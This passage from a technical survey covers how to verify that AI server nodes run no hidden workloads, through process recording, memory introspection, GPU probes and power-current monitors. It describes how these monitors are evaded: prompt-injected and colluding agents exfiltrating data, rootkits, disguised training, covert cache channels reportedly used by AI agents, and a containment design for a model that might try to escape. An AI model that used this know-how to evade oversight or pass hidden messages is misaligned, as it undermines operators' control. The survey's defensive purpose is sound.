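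Recording has to begin early because a process that was already running when the recorder started produces no start event. The operator should therefore take a snapshot of the running processes first, then update it as events arrive. The recorder also has to cover processes that copy themselves, as many servers do to create workers. A copy does not load a new program file, so a recorder that watches only for program loads would miss it. Code that an attacker runs inside an existing process may not produce a start event.

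The rules also need testing, because a verifier cannot be sure from a rule's text which events it will match. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) criticises Falco and Tetragon because only their implementations define exactly what a rule means.

### AEGIS and the behaviour of declared programs

A program can be on the allowlist and still do something its operator never approved. AI agents make this more likely, because an attacker can sometimes redirect an agent through the data it reads. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system built to detect this on research clusters.

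AEGIS gives each agent a profile that lists the files its task allows it to read, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may start, and its limits on time, memory and data volume. The profile is tied to the agent's job number in Slurm, the scheduler. On each node, an eBPF program records six kinds of system call, which open, read and write files, make connections, send data and start programs. A collector signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier, once a second by default.

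The verifier compares each bundle with the agent's profile. It also checks for links between agents, such as one agent reading a file shortly after another writes it. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or stop it and revoke its credentials.

Li and colleagues ran four classes of attack on a server with 256 processor cores, three times each. AEGIS detected all twelve.

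| Attack class | Guarantee that failed | What AEGIS flagged | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files | Data on shared storage cannot redirect the agent | A forbidden file path and an unapproved network address | 68 bytes |
| Co-location | Another user's job on the node cannot redirect the agent | A breach of the network rules | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | An approved tool returns honest results | Access to a sensitive file, and data leaving the system | 519 bytes |
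| Coordinated agents | Agents with separate tasks do not pass data to each other | A forbidden path, and one agent reading what another wrote | 503 bytes |

The median delay before detection was about 500 milliseconds for every class, mostly because each attack in the test began halfway through a one-second interval. An attack at the start of an interval would take nearly a second to detect. The median rose to 5 seconds with a ten-second interval and fell to 50 milliseconds with a 100-millisecond interval. The verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time at the default setting. In a deliberately harsh test that only opened or read files, the recording made those operations take 24–28% longer.

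AEGIS can also search for known attack patterns, or signatures, though this is off by default. In a simulated version of the tests with signatures off, its constraints, which include the data limits, the rules about sensitive files and the comparison between agents, caught three of the four attacks. A minimal policy that only restricted file paths caught none. Four attacks is a small sample, and Li and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence, so these results are weak evidence of how AEGIS would do against an attacker it was not built for. They found no false alarms in six ordinary workflows totalling 42 actions, which is also a small sample.

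AEGIS detects when an agent starts a tool that its profile does not allow, or when an approved tool reads the wrong file. But it monitors only declared agents and does not list every process on the node. An undeclared program that sat in memory and never interacted with an agent would not violate any agent's profile. AEGIS can therefore supplement an allowlist but not replace it. The co-location attack depends on another user's job sharing the node, so reserving the node would prevent it.

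Li and colleagues assume that the attacker starts without access to root, the account with full administrative rights. They also trust the kernel, the collector on each node and the scheduler, and say that AEGIS does not solve the problem of a malicious kernel.

### When the kernel gives false answers

All of these tools, including the event recorders and `nvidia-smi`, get their information from the kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can hide a process from them while it keeps running, so the tools can produce an incomplete list even when they work correctly. Software that hides its activity in this way is called a *rootkit*. Running more tools on the same machine helps only if the intruder failed to hide the process from one of them.

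Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealmEye*, used Diamorphine, a publicly available rootkit, to hide a process running in a virtual machine. The process disappeared from `ps` and `/proc`, but their tool still found its process ID and name by reading the kernel's internal list directly from memory, from outside the virtual machine. Without the rootkit, the tool's list exactly matched the one reported inside the virtual machine.

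The outside list was correct because Diamorphine changes only what the kernel reports to programs and leaves the kernel's internal list intact. A more thorough rootkit could also falsify the internal list. But the hidden process needs processor time to do anything, so the kernel still has to keep track of it somewhere.

### Reading memory from outside

A verifier who does not trust a kernel can bypass it and read the machine's memory from somewhere the kernel does not control. For a virtual machine, the verifier can do this from the hypervisor, a method called *virtual machine introspection*.

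Google Cloud sells a service of this kind, VM Threat Detection. It scans the memory of each virtual machine soon after creation and then every 30 minutes, with no software inside the guest. It compares the guest kernel's code with known hashes. It also looks for processes that are in the *run queue*, the kernel's list of processes ready to use a processor, but missing from the main process list. Because the kernel uses the two lists for different purposes, a rootkit that falsifies one may leave the other unchanged.

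An idle process is not in the run queue, so this comparison finds a hidden process only if it is active during a scan. If scans run every 30 minutes, a two-second process has about a 0.1% chance of coinciding with one. A hidden process that stays in memory but is active 1% of the time has a 1% chance per scan, or about 38% over a day's 48 scans.

Reading memory while the guest runs can also give inconsistent results, because the kernel may be halfway through changing a list. Pausing the guest avoids this but interrupts its work. *Inside Out* presents GOODKIT, a system that runs small observer virtual machines beside the hypervisor. It takes the kernel's locks into account when reading memory, so it does not need the heavy pausing of earlier tools.

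Introspection requires the verifier to trust the hypervisor instead of the guest's kernel. This suits a cloud provider that wants to check its tenants, but a tenant has to trust the provider to report the result truthfully. *BlueGuard* (2025) points out that existing introspection systems cannot inspect a hypervisor or a bare metal machine. Many AI servers run without a hypervisor, so their operators need another method.

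One option is to copy all of the node's memory and analyse the copy on another computer. Investigators do this after break-ins, often with an open-source program called Volatility. The analyst can read the kernel's process list and also search the entire copy for data structured like a process record. This search may reveal a process that a rootkit removed from the list, but it also finds the remains of processes that ended normally.

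Copying the example server's 2 TB of system memory over a 400-gigabit link would take at least 40 seconds. Unless the server stops during that time, the copy will mix records from different moments. If a program on the server makes the copy, a compromised kernel could falsify it. The copy may contain users' messages and parts of the model's weights, so an operator who distrusts the inspector will not want to hand it over.

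### Monitoring from a network card

The operator can also use a separate processor in the same server to read the host's memory. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes a service that runs on a BlueField-3 card, the model in the example server. The card reads selected parts of the host's memory and reconstructs the list of processes, with no agent on the host. It reports each program's hash, arguments, user and parent, and which GPU it uses. An operator can give the service a list of approved hashes. One of its high-severity alerts is "Process Hidden", though the guide doesn't explain how the service decides that a process is hidden.

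Argus scans at intervals, so the polling formula also applies to it. With a one-second delay between scans, a process that runs for two seconds will normally appear if each scan is quick. Administrators can also set a maximum number of processes to read, and the service sends a message if it reaches that limit. A verifier should look for this message, because the list may be incomplete once the limit is reached.

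Argus requires changes to the node. The operator must switch the BlueField-3 card from its usual mode on the example server to the one in which it runs its own operating system. This would add a computer that can read all of the host's memory, and the operator would have to include it in the allowlist. The host must also let devices address its memory directly. That setting can apply to other devices too, which increases the damage a compromised device could do.

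A card like this is more independent than any program on the host, but not fully independent, because some of the settings that determine what it can read belong to the host. A compromised kernel may be able to change them, so the verifier should treat missing data from the card as a warning. For an operator checking its own servers, the card is probably the most practical way to get a second process list from a bare metal node. An inspector who distrusts the operator would first have to establish what software the card is running.

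### Turning raw memory into a process list

From outside the kernel, memory is a long series of bytes with no labels. Researchers call the difficulty of recovering processes and files from it the *semantic gap*. A tool that wants a process list has to reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. Find where the kernel is in memory, which changes at each restart because Linux chooses the location at random.
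2. Find one process record.
3. Read the process's number and name from the correct positions in the record.
4. Follow the record's pointer to the next one, converting the kernel's address into a physical location.
5. Continue until the pointers lead back to the first record.

The positions in the third step vary with the kernel's version and build options. If the tool's map is wrong by eight bytes, the tool may read part of another field as the name. An error in the pointer's position is worse, because the tool may miss the rest of the list.

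Given a correct map, listing the processes takes little computation. Qu and colleagues needed five address conversions per process, at about 4,500 processor cycles each. That comes to about 1.13 million cycles for 50 processes, close to the 1.16 million they measured. Their emulator did not model the processor's caches, so the time on real hardware is unknown.

The source of the map matters more for security. NVIDIA's service selects a map for the host's kernel version and normally generates one if none exists. If that fails, the administrator follows the guide and runs a script on the monitored server, so a dishonest operator could supply a false map. An inspector should build the map from its own copy of the approved kernel. Qu and colleagues locate the kernel without an outside map by starting from an address in a processor register.

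Even a large cloud provider found it difficult to identify unauthorised processes. Google Cloud's scanner could at first report only that some process on a machine was mining cryptocurrency. When Google Cloud later announced that the scanner could name the process responsible, it claimed success only in "the vast majority of instances".

### Encrypted guests

Confidential computing blocks inspection from outside because neither the hypervisor nor a network card can read a guest's private memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the hypervisor on AMD's processors can read only ciphertext, and that guests on current processors can block access to the ciphertext too. Google Cloud therefore excludes confidential virtual machines from its scans.

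Turning on this protection makes it harder for the host to steal the weights, but it also hides any rootkit inside the guest from outside scanners. Researchers have tried to restore inspection without giving the hypervisor access. *00SEVen* (2024) puts an inspection program inside the guest on AMD processors, at a privilege level that the guest's own kernel cannot reach. Arm's version of confidential computing has no such levels within a guest, so Qu and colleagues put their inspection code in the trusted software that manages confidential guests.

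The hypervisor could still warn a rootkit that a scan is about to start, giving it time to make the system look normal again. RealmEye has a mode in which the trusted software chooses the scan times and hides them from the hypervisor. Qu and colleagues tested it only on an emulator, because no commercial hardware with this Arm feature existed yet.

Both systems report to the owner of the virtual machine, so they suit a tenant who suspects an intruder. An inspector who suspects the owner could use them only if the owner let the inspector receive the results directly.

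### Comparing two lists

A hidden process can appear as a difference between two lists of the same processes from different sources. The comparison works only if the sources fail in different ways. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, warns that separate sources are not necessarily independent. `ps` and Falco are separate programs, but a compromised kernel could mislead both. `ps` and a network card are a better pair, although a kernel that falsified its internal list might still mislead both.

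In this invented example, the operating system produces its list at 12:00:00 and a network card reads the host's memory four seconds later.

| Process | Started | Operating system's list | Card's list | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4120, model server | 08:02:11 | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| 4388, metrics exporter | 08:02:40 | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| 9071, log clean-up | 11:59:58 | Yes | No | Innocent: it finished at 12:00:01 |
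| 9102, health check | 12:00:02 | No | Yes | Innocent: it started after the first list |
| 6650, unknown program | 09:14:27 | No | Yes | None found |

Process 6650 had been running for almost three hours, so an accurate list at 12:00:00 would have included it. Unless the card misread the memory, something on the host is hiding the process.

Innocent mismatches can outnumber real ones. If the node starts a health check every ten seconds and each lasts at least four seconds, about 40% of comparisons will find a check that started between the two lists. At one comparison a minute, that is about 576 innocent mismatches a day, and an operator who investigated each by hand would soon give up.

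Start times remove most of these mismatches, but a compromised kernel could falsify a start time in memory. It is safer for the card to read memory twice, with the operating system making its list in between. A process that appears in both readings must have been running when the list was made, so if the list omits it, the two sources conflict regardless of the recorded start time. The verifier should match processes by more than their process IDs, because Linux reuses them, and should convert any IDs that come from inside a container.

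Brömme recommends reporting a conflict between sources as a finding, separate from any conclusion about which source is correct. This seems right for process lists, because the card's map could be wrong after a kernel update. A wrong map would usually garble many entries, while a rootkit would more likely produce one or two clear discrepancies.

To follow up a discrepancy, the verifier can run commands inside the affected machine, as Google Cloud's *Inspect a VM for signs of kernel memory tampering* recommends for confirming a finding. Signs of tampering would strengthen the case, but the verifier learns little from a clean result, because it came from the kernel under suspicion.

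## Detecting undeclared work from timing, power and current

A hidden process that computes on a GPU uses processing time, memory and electricity. A verifier can measure these effects and compare them with those of the declared workload running alone. The comparison can reveal undeclared work even if the kernel's process list is inaccurate, but it rarely identifies the program responsible.

Two programs computing on one GPU at the same time compete for its processing units and memory bandwidth, so both usually run more slowly. If their combined data does not fit in the GPU's memory, some of it has to move to system memory, which the GPU can reach only over a much slower link. Extra computation also draws more power, and switching between programs changes how the current varies from one millisecond to the next.

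To detect undeclared work from timing, power or current, the verifier has to know how the node behaves when only the declared workload is running. This is difficult for a model server, because its speed and power draw also change with the number of users.

### Timed tasks for the GPU

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested four probes that need no trusted hardware or software on the machine. The verifier sends the GPU a task, checks that the response is correct and times it, because a busy GPU takes longer to respond.

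| Probe | Task | What the task competes for |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | General processing units and memory |
| Delay function | Square a large number over and over, with each step needing the last result | General processing units |
| Matrix multiplication | Solve a similar puzzle by multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Tensor cores, which do most of a language model's arithmetic |
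| Memory residency | Hash random data that should be in the GPU's own memory | GPU memory |

The time a proof-of-work search takes is random. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the GPU needs $1/p$ attempts on average. About 5% of searches take more than three times the average even on an otherwise idle GPU, so one slow response is weak evidence of undeclared work. Averaging 300 responses, the number in these tests, reduces the random error to about 6%. The matrix puzzle's time varies in the same way, but the delay function's time is much more predictable.

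Monfared and colleagues ran the proof of work on a small T4 GPU alongside two language models. The model that occupied 9 GB slowed the search more than the one that occupied 2 GB. Larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle on an H100.

The residency probe stored 60 GB of random data in an H100's memory. At unpredictable moments, the verifier sent a new random value, and the GPU had to hash it together with the stored data, reading that data in an unpredictable order. The response took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in system memory instead. Running a 72-billion-parameter model beside the probe pushed part of the data out of GPU memory and visibly delayed the response.

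The residency probe resembles a proof of secure erasure that covers part of the memory while the model keeps running. On an 80 GB H100, the probe would leave 20 GB where an undeclared program could fit without displacing any data. If the delay grows in proportion to the displaced data, a 100 MB program that did displace data would add only about 0.6 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network delay could easily hide.

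The residency probe barely affected the declared model's speed or power use, but it takes up a large part of the GPU memory that the model could otherwise use. The other three probes draw extra power because they run continuously. The proof-of-work and delay probes also slowed the model noticeably.

Monfared and colleagues did not set detection thresholds or measure error rates, so the probes' false alarm rate is still unknown. A slow response shows only that the GPU is busy, which could also happen if the declared model suddenly gets more users. The probes are probably most useful when the operator has declared a GPU idle, or when the declared load is very steady.

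### Recorded profiles of GPU programs

A model server runs many short programs on a GPU, each doing one step of the calculation. These programs are called kernels, but are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares each kernel with a profile from a run known to be good.

ShadowScope reads the GPU's performance counters, which record events such as executed instructions and memory reads. To find where each program begins and ends, it inserts short marker programs that perform an otherwise rare operation. It then compares the counter readings with each program's recorded profile and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

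The researchers tested the software version on two NVIDIA GPUs, with 100 normal and 100 attacked runs for each program.

| Guarantee that failed | Programs tested | Average detection | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program runs only its own code | 7 benchmarks | 96% | 9% |
| A model runs all of its layers | 4 image models | 95% | 2% |
| Memory keeps its contents when other programs run | 7 benchmarks | 100% | 4% |
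| Other programs cannot block access to memory | 7 benchmarks | 100% | 4% |

Very short programs were harder to check because the counters produced too few readings. For one sorting program, detection fell to 87% and false alarms rose to 25%.

Another program on the same GPU can carry out two of these attacks, so the tool can detect some hostile programs. However, when Almusaddar and colleagues ran a small, harmless program beside an image model, the similarity between the model's readings and its normal ones fell only from 0.98 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. They treat this drop as noise that the tool should tolerate, but a verifier checking the isolation claim would want it to trigger an alarm.

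The counters ShadowScope uses cover only GPU programs launched from the same context as the profiler, so an undeclared process would show up only through its effect on declared programs. The verifier also has to trust the counters. ShadowScope is therefore better evidence that declared programs are running correctly than that nothing else is running.

The paper also proposes a hardware-assisted version, with counters in each of the GPU's processing units and a checker on the chip. This version slowed programs by 4.6% on average and by 9.2% in the worst case. These figures come from a simulation of a small, much older GPU, so the slowdown on a current AI chip is unknown.

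### What a power meter can rule out

A verifier can avoid relying on the GPU's counters by putting its own meter on the power supply. The simplest approach is to measure the total energy used and calculate how much computation it could have powered. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows why this gives only a loose limit.

The energy cost of an operation is not fixed. It depends on the number format, the values that the chip multiplies and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the operator declares $D$ operations, which could honestly cost anywhere from $r_{\text{low}}$ to $r_{\text{high}}$ each. Let $r_{\text{hidden}}$ be the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation, and $\Delta E$ the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, such as fans. The energy reading then limits the hidden work $H$ to

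$$H \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,D + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}.$$

For example, 100 declared operations might use between 0.8 and 1 joule each. If the operator runs them with 80 joules, the verifier still has to accept a reading of 100 joules, because an honest run could have used that much. The operator could use the spare 20 joules for 40 hidden operations at 0.5 joules each. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which can lower that number.

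Measurements from A100 GPUs gave a worst-case limit on hidden work of 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a number format that the chip processes faster. The 1.16 figure combines several worst cases that may not be possible together, but a schedule designed to match an honest run's energy use could still hide work equal to at least 41% of capacity. When the verifier could re-run the declared work and had the most information about how the chip was operating, the limit fell to 5.9%, or about 11 GPU-hours a day on the example server.

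The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. Training a model repeats a cycle of heavy computation and quieter communication between chips, often about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this cycle in simulated readings from a meter for a whole data centre, with no measurements from a real facility. When the operator made no attempt to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even if it works in a real facility, a building's meter is better suited to finding a large training run than to finding one unauthorised program on one node.

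### A current probe on one GPU

Tom Kimpson, the lead author of both power papers, moved the measurement to a single GPU, an H200 NVL, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The probe was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current without touching the wire. It took about 200,000 readings a second from the GPU's supply cable. Software on the GPU cannot alter the readings directly, but it can change how much current the GPU draws.

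Kimpson recorded current for 23.4 hours across 62 runs. The declared work consisted of a language model processing prompts, the same model generating text, and the GPU idling. The undeclared work included undisguised training, training disguised in five ways, and some calculations unrelated to AI.

The monitor learns only what declared work looks like, and treats anything else as suspicious:

1. It cuts the recording into windows of five seconds.
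2. It describes each window with 25 numbers, such as how the signal divides between fast and slow variations. None of them depends on the overall size of the current.
3. An *isolation forest* scores each window by how unusual it is. The forest consists of 500 trees that split the declared recordings at random points. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits and gets a high score.
4. The monitor flags any window that scores higher than 95% of the windows in a separate recording of declared work.
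5. In continuous use, it examines a new, overlapping window every second. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows are flagged.

The verifier therefore does not need examples of training, or a guess about how an operator might disguise it.

| Test | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training and declared inference resident together | 3 runs, with training shares of 25%, 50% and 75% | Every window flagged |
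| Each of the other four disguises | 10 runs | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |
| Training taking turns with inference, in continuous monitoring | 188 episodes, each lasting 5.1–240 seconds | All detected, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds |
| Declared text generation, in continuous monitoring | 0.475 hours | No alarms |
| Declared idle time, in continuous monitoring | 8.35 hours | One alarm |

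The tests in the first row are the most relevant to the isolation claim because two processes shared the GPU the whole time. But they are weaker evidence than the continuous test, because the recordings came from the development period and there was only one run for each share of training. The final test day included no co-located training, so nobody has measured how quickly the monitor would detect it in continuous use.

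In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began, because episodes followed each other closely. Kimpson counted these 47 as detected after checking that the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. The median delay comes from episodes that set off a new alarm.

The test raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time. It generated text for only 0.475 hours, with no alarms. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour, the chance of seeing none in $E$ hours is $e^{-\lambda E}$. With $E = 0.475$, this chance falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about 6.3. The test therefore cannot rule out six false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day, on a GPU that is generating text. A longer recording would settle the rate, which matters greatly to anyone monitoring a large fleet.

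The margin between declared and hidden work was also small. The flagging threshold was a score of 0.629, and the lowest-scoring window in the hardest co-location run scored 0.658. A few windows of declared text generation scored above 0.658. Declared work can also vary from day to day. In a separate check, when the reference was a short recording from one day, 29% of the text generation from other days was flagged. The verifier should therefore record declared work over several sessions, as in the main test.

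### How far the result extends

These tests ran a 168-million-parameter model on one GPU, with three kinds of declared work. Asad and Grunseid ran a model over a thousand times larger, with 229 billion parameters, on B200 GPUs. An operator serving several models to a changing number of users would have to declare and record much more, and the wider the range of declared work, the more easily undeclared work could resemble some of it.

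Kimpson also tested only disguises that were fixed in advance. A determined operator would study the monitor and adjust its hidden work until the alarms stopped.

All the hidden work was training, and it took at least a quarter of the GPU's time in the co-location runs. A second copy of the declared model serving unapproved customers would probably be much harder to detect, because its current would look like that of declared work.

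Installing the probe could also be a problem. An H200 NVL is a plug-in card with its own supply cable, but the GPUs in the example server draw power through a shared board. A verifier would need to measure somewhere on that board or use one probe for several GPUs, which the study did not try.

### Loud and silent failure

A monitor of this kind depends on the quality of its *reference*, the recordings of declared work it learns from. Kimpson distinguishes two failures that a bad reference can cause. In a *loud* failure, the monitor raises false alarms about declared work. In a *silent* failure, it misses hidden work but raises no false alarms, so it appears to work well.

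A monitor that had learned only from text generation, with no idle time in its reference, was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. The monitor was useless, but the verifier could see from the alarms that something was wrong and record the work missing from the reference.

A similar mistake caused a silent failure. The monitor again learned only from text generation, but this time the separate recording used to set the threshold included idle time. Idle windows scored as highly unusual and raised the threshold so far that hidden training fell below it. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work.

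The verifier could expose this fault by testing the monitor on openly run training as a positive control, since the broken monitor flagged only 0.17% of windows during such training. An untrustworthy reference recording can also make the monitor fail silently, so the verifier has to supervise the recording instead of accepting one from the operator.

### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

Other researchers have trained classifiers on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) also clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply of an H200 NVL. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier first labels a trace as AI work or other work, then labels AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models absent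 from its training data.

Training stands out mainly because of the step that updates the model's weights. This step spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the current briefly drops.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of traces for three disguises, but only 48–88% for the hardest. Adding a rule that detects the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69% on the four models for which the paper gives figures.

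Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 162 workloads on nine types of GPU. They collected nine readings from the GPU itself once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, through the NVIDIA library that `nvidia-smi` uses. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate overall, and it worked well on a type of GPU missing from its training data if that data covered the other eight.

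The detection rate fell to 43–87% on new disguises designed by an evader who had studied an earlier version of the detector. The approach also requires trustworthy readings. An intruder who controls the driver could replace them with readings from permitted work, so Rahman and Tajdari call for tamper-resistant hardware to collect and sign the readings. An external probe avoids this problem, but the verifier has to install and guard it.

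| | Kimpson's monitor | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Supply current, 200,000 readings a second | Supply current, about 10 million readings a second | Nine GPU readings, once a second |
| Learns from | Declared work | Labelled training, inference and other work | Labelled training, inference and other work |
| Hardware | One H200 | One H200 | Nine types of GPU |
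| Models | One, with 168 million parameters | 17, with 4–21 billion parameters | Many, including several with 70 billion parameters or more |
| Hardest unfamiliar disguise | Not included in the tests | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule | 43–87% detected |
| Meaning of an alarm | Work that differs from the declaration | Training | Training |

These figures do not show which method is best, because each study used different workloads and disguises. Kimpson made a more direct comparison by training a classifier on recordings from the monitored GPU. The classifier also detected every co-location window and all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms during the 0.475 hours of declared text generation, which is too short a period to establish a reliable difference.

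Moving a classifier to a new setting was riskier. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's data, one trained with disguised examples and one without. The one trained without them completely missed the co-location run in which training took half the GPU's time. The other caught that run but also labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training. The rebuilt classifiers were somewhat less accurate than the originals even on the original data, so the published ones might have done better.

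A monitor that learns from declared work seems better suited to testing the isolation claim than a classifier that looks only for training. When the GPU ran undeclared calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier trained on the same GPU raised no alarm. A classifier may be more practical if the declared work is too varied to record in full and the verifier only wants to know whether someone is training a model.

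### Programs that leave no measurable trace

All these methods detect activity or displaced memory. A dormant program does not slow the model, and the residency probe can detect the program only if it pushes other data out of GPU memory. Any power it uses would be hard to separate from the normal variation in the server's power draw.

Short bursts of work are also hard to detect. The shortest training episode in the continuous test lasted 5.1 seconds. A program that used the GPU for a tenth of a second would affect only 2% of a five-second window, and none of the studies shows whether a monitor would detect it.

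A program that copies users' messages could run entirely on the main processors, so a probe on the GPU's power supply would miss it. A meter for the whole server would also measure the program's power, but one busy processor core might add only 5 or 10 watts to a machine that can draw about 14,000. To find such a program, the verifier has to examine the node's memory or the connections through which the copied messages would leave.

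## Shared hardware and services that a process list does not show

Copied messages can leave a node by routes that no process list covers. Outsiders can also learn about a model, or change what it does, through hardware that two workloads share or services on other machines. None of these routes needs an unlisted program on the node, so a node can be free of unauthorised processes and still not be fully isolated.

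### Processor caches

A processor keeps recently used data in *caches*, small memories that are much faster than the main one. Programs on the same processor usually share the largest cache, so each program's activity affects how quickly the others run. A program that observes these changes in speed may learn something about another program's data, which makes the cache a side channel. Two cooperating programs can also use the cache to communicate, as a covert channel, even if the operator has removed every network connection between them.

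AI agents in separate virtual machines could communicate through shared hardware, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026). This broke the guarantee that a hypervisor stops its guests from exchanging information. An allowlist would not have helped, because both agents could have been on it.

The harm a covert channel can do depends on its speed. At 100 bits a second, a channel could send a 256-bit encryption key in under three seconds and about a megabyte of text in a day. Copying the 229-billion-parameter model that Asad and Grunseid tested, at one byte per parameter, would take about 580 years. Such a channel could leak keys and let agents coordinate, but it is too slow for stealing a large model's weights.

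Reserving the whole node keeps other users' programs out of the caches, but the model still shares them with the other declared programs. The example server has two processors with separate caches, so its operator could run the model-serving software on one and everything else on the other. The two sets of programs would still share the kernel, the drives and the links between components.

### Guillotine's separate cores

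*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes building a stricter separation into the hardware. The design is meant to contain a model that might study its restraints to escape, so the hypervisor that supervises the model must not share a cache with it. *Model cores* run only the model's code, and *hypervisor cores* run only the hypervisor. Each group has its own memory, and the model cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor cores' memory.

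The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its memory, and clear its caches. A model could otherwise hide information in the caches and retrieve it later, acting as both sender and receiver of a covert channel. The hypervisor can also stop the model from creating new executable code. Some model-serving software compiles code as it runs and would have to change.

The model cannot directly access any device, including the GPUs. To use one, it writes a request to memory it shares with the hypervisor and signals a hypervisor core. That core checks the request, carries it out if it is reasonable, and writes the result to the same memory. The hypervisor can therefore log everything that passes between the model and the outside.

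In Mickens and colleagues' design, five of seven administrators must agree to loosen the restrictions on the model, but any three can tighten them. Before loading a model, the administrators' console uses remote attestation to check the hardware and the hypervisor. Inspectors must also visit regularly to check the known hardware and confirm that nobody has added more.

Guillotine has no prototype or measurements, and it would need new processors. Sending every GPU command through a hypervisor core would also add delay, and Asad and Grunseid's tests suggest the delay could be large for work that sends many small commands. The design does little inside the GPU, where most of a model's computation happens. It separates the model from its hypervisor but does not describe separate caches for two models on one machine, so an operator would probably still want to reserve the whole node.

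### Accelerator memory

GPU memory can hold data after the program that wrote it has ended. In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The flaw let one program read data that another had left in the GPU's *local memory*, a small working area beside the processing units. The firm's researchers recovered enough of this data to reconstruct a language model's replies to another user.

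The researchers did not find the flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs, so it does not affect the example server. Apple fixed it in newer chips, Qualcomm and Imagination released patches, and AMD planned an optional mode that clears the memory between programs.

The general remedy is *scrubbing*, or overwriting memory before the next program can use it. On a reserved node, this matters most at the start and end of the reservation. The verifier should ask which component scrubs the memory and whether scrubbing also happens after a crash.

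GPU memory can also fail in a way that lets one program damage another's data, even though a program is supposed to be able to change only its own memory. University of Toronto researchers demonstrated this in 2025 with GPUHammer, on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU. Changing a single bit cut an image model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. In 2026, related research called GPUBreach used such changes to take control of the host.

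After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised turning on error correction, which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair a wrong one. On the A6000, this slowed models by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. The B200's memory has error correction built in. Error correction can fail when several bits change together, so keeping other users off the GPU is the stronger remedy. The GPU also counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise in that count is a reason to investigate.

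### Devices that can read memory directly

Network cards, drives and GPUs can read and write system memory without going through the kernel each time. This *direct memory access* makes them fast, but a device with malicious firmware could use it to copy the model's data without starting a process. The example server has at least 28 such devices: eight GPUs, ten network cards and ten drives.

The kernel can limit each device to the memory it needs. A part of the processor called the *IOMMU* enforces this by checking the addresses that devices use. This protection fails if an administrator has turned the IOMMU off or given devices unrestricted access to memory. An operator who uses NVIDIA's Argus service should confirm that the access Argus needs is granted only to the card it runs on.

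In AI clusters, other machines can often access a node's memory directly. With *remote direct memory access*, one server can read or write part of another's memory without any program on the second server handling the transfer. Models that run across several servers often depend on this. The verifier therefore needs to know which servers can reach which parts of the node's memory, and whether the network blocks all other servers.

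The management controller can compromise a server even without access to its memory. Besides controlling the power and showing the screen, most controllers can present a file to the server as if someone had plugged in a drive. In March 2025, the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let people log in without valid credentials to management software from AMI, which several server makers use. Three months later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw among those attackers were exploiting.

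Operators can put the controller on its own restricted network, keep its firmware current and turn off unused features. If someone restarts the server through the controller, the restart count in the next TPM quote will show it, but the node's operating system will probably have no record of someone only watching the screen.

### Services that the node depends on

Most AI nodes download software from a *package mirror*, an internal server that supplies copies of public software. They also load the model's weights from shared storage and fetch passwords and keys from a credential store. These services run on other machines, so the clean node claim can still be true of a node that uses them, but they can prevent full isolation because many nodes use the same service and it may be able to carry data between them.

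Two jobs that can write to the same folder on shared storage can exchange files. Anyone who can write to the folder holding the weights can change the model the node loads next. The operator can prevent this by giving the node read-only access to the weights and checking their hash at every start.

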